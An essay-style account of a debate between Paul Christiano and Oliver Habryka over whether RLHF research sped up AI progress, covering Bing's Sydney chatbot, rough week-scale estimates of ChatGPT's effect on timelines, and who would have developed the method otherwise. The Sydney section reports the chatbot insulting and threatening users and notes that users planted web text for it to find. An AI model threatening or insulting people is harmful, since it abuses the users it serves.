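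### What Sydney showed

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF, and Habryka saw the launch as the missing test of that approach. If Branwen was right, Habryka argued, the next-best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and Microsoft would probably have to use RLHF to fix it.

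Another commenter on Christiano's post thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, and the commenter said that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical, and offered to bet that without RLHF Sydney would keep failing much more seriously than ChatGPT.

Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time, and some users deliberately put text online for it to find. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, rather than by using RLHF or more supervised training. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because the account of its training recipe is based on a guess and there are several other possible explanations for its behavior.

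One commenter in the discussion suggested that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. Having fewer terrible answers would barely change average scores on ordinary questions, but it matters a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot. If this is right, Christiano could be correct about the typical answer and Habryka about the commercial obstacle.

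Google was using RLHF for Gemini by the end of 2023, and DeepSeek used learned models of human preferences for R1. Companies with no particular attachment to the method evidently found it worth the expense, which counts against Christiano's view that it made little difference. But by then they were copying a published method, so their choices don't show how soon they would have developed it themselves.

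### Days, weeks or months

The two men also tried to estimate the size of the effect. Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, largely because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this totally unreasonable. He thought that if one product could have so large an effect, the effects of GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and everything else would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

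He later withdrew part of that objection on mathematical grounds. Independent effects partly cancel, because some raise investment and others lower it, so it is their squares that add. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total movement is √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. A field whose investment varies by $100 billion can therefore contain many $10 billion events.

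The rest of the gap was mostly a misunderstanding. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this and guessed that such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought this money would have three to five times the effect of average AI spending, because more of it would go directly into building general intelligence. That would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, which brought his own estimate to 8 to 16 weeks.

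| Who | What he was estimating | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano's smallest figure comes from a footnote he added long after publishing the post. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. The arithmetic is consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

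None of these is an estimate for the 2017 project. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. That covers everyone who worked on the method up to 2022, so the 2017 paper's share would be smaller. When Reuters reported in February that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. He and Christiano both said they were guessing. Still, their disagreement had sounded irreconcilable, and it shrank to a couple of months. Christiano was judging his own work, while Habryka was judging a product he had already seen succeed.

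### The method, its date and who had it first

"Would it have happened anyway?" can mean three things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The method would almost certainly exist without this project. Akrour's group had the basic loop in 2012, Warnell's group had a deep version of TAMER within months of the 2017 paper, and researchers in machine translation and summarisation had begun fitting reward models to ratings of text. If the field had grown out of TAMER or translation, it could well have settled on scores instead of comparisons, and an assistant trained on five-star ratings would have had different faults. Christiano also mentioned a possibility he had discussed at OpenAI, that later models might predict human judgements so well that developers would not need to collect new ones, in which case the human-comparison stage would be brief or never happen.

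It is harder to estimate when the labs would have reached the method. OpenAI's failed 2017 prototype suggests that nobody could have trained a good assistant this way much before GPT-2, however early they had the idea. After GPT-3, the incentive was obvious and the components were public. Without the project, the first large language models trained on human comparisons might have arrived a year or two later than 2019, at a guess. The delay to products would probably have been shorter, because OpenAI could have released a chat model trained by imitation, and Christiano may be right that most users would have been nearly as impressed.

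The third possibility, that safety researchers would not have had the method first, seems most likely without the project. Knox and Stone wanted ordinary people to be able to teach agents, Akrour's group wanted to program robots, and the translation researchers wanted better translations. Christiano, by contrast, wanted a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. He argued that starting early would let researchers encounter real failures sooner and give developers a clean method with a reward they could adjust, instead of ad hoc fixes.

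One critic in the thread argued that this defence undermined itself, because if RLHF was inevitable, working on it achieved nothing, and if it was not, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect anyone has in science. The reply is sound, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, since work that gives safety research a year's head start also gives products a head start of up to a year.

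The value of the head start depends on what people did with it. The objection Christiano found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work did not perform well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something better suited to small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, but his estimate of the model size needed was off by about two orders of magnitude. The early start was not wasted, however, because it produced OpenAI's measurements of over-optimisation in 2020, before any company had a popular assistant to protect.

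He also thought critics had a better case that safety researchers did harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF. The two are difficult to separate if Amodei's recollection is even partly right, since he remembered RLHF as the reason for scaling those models up. If the project moved the date of RLHF by a year, it may have had a larger effect by giving people at OpenAI one more reason to build GPT-3. Neither Christiano nor Habryka tried to estimate that effect separately.
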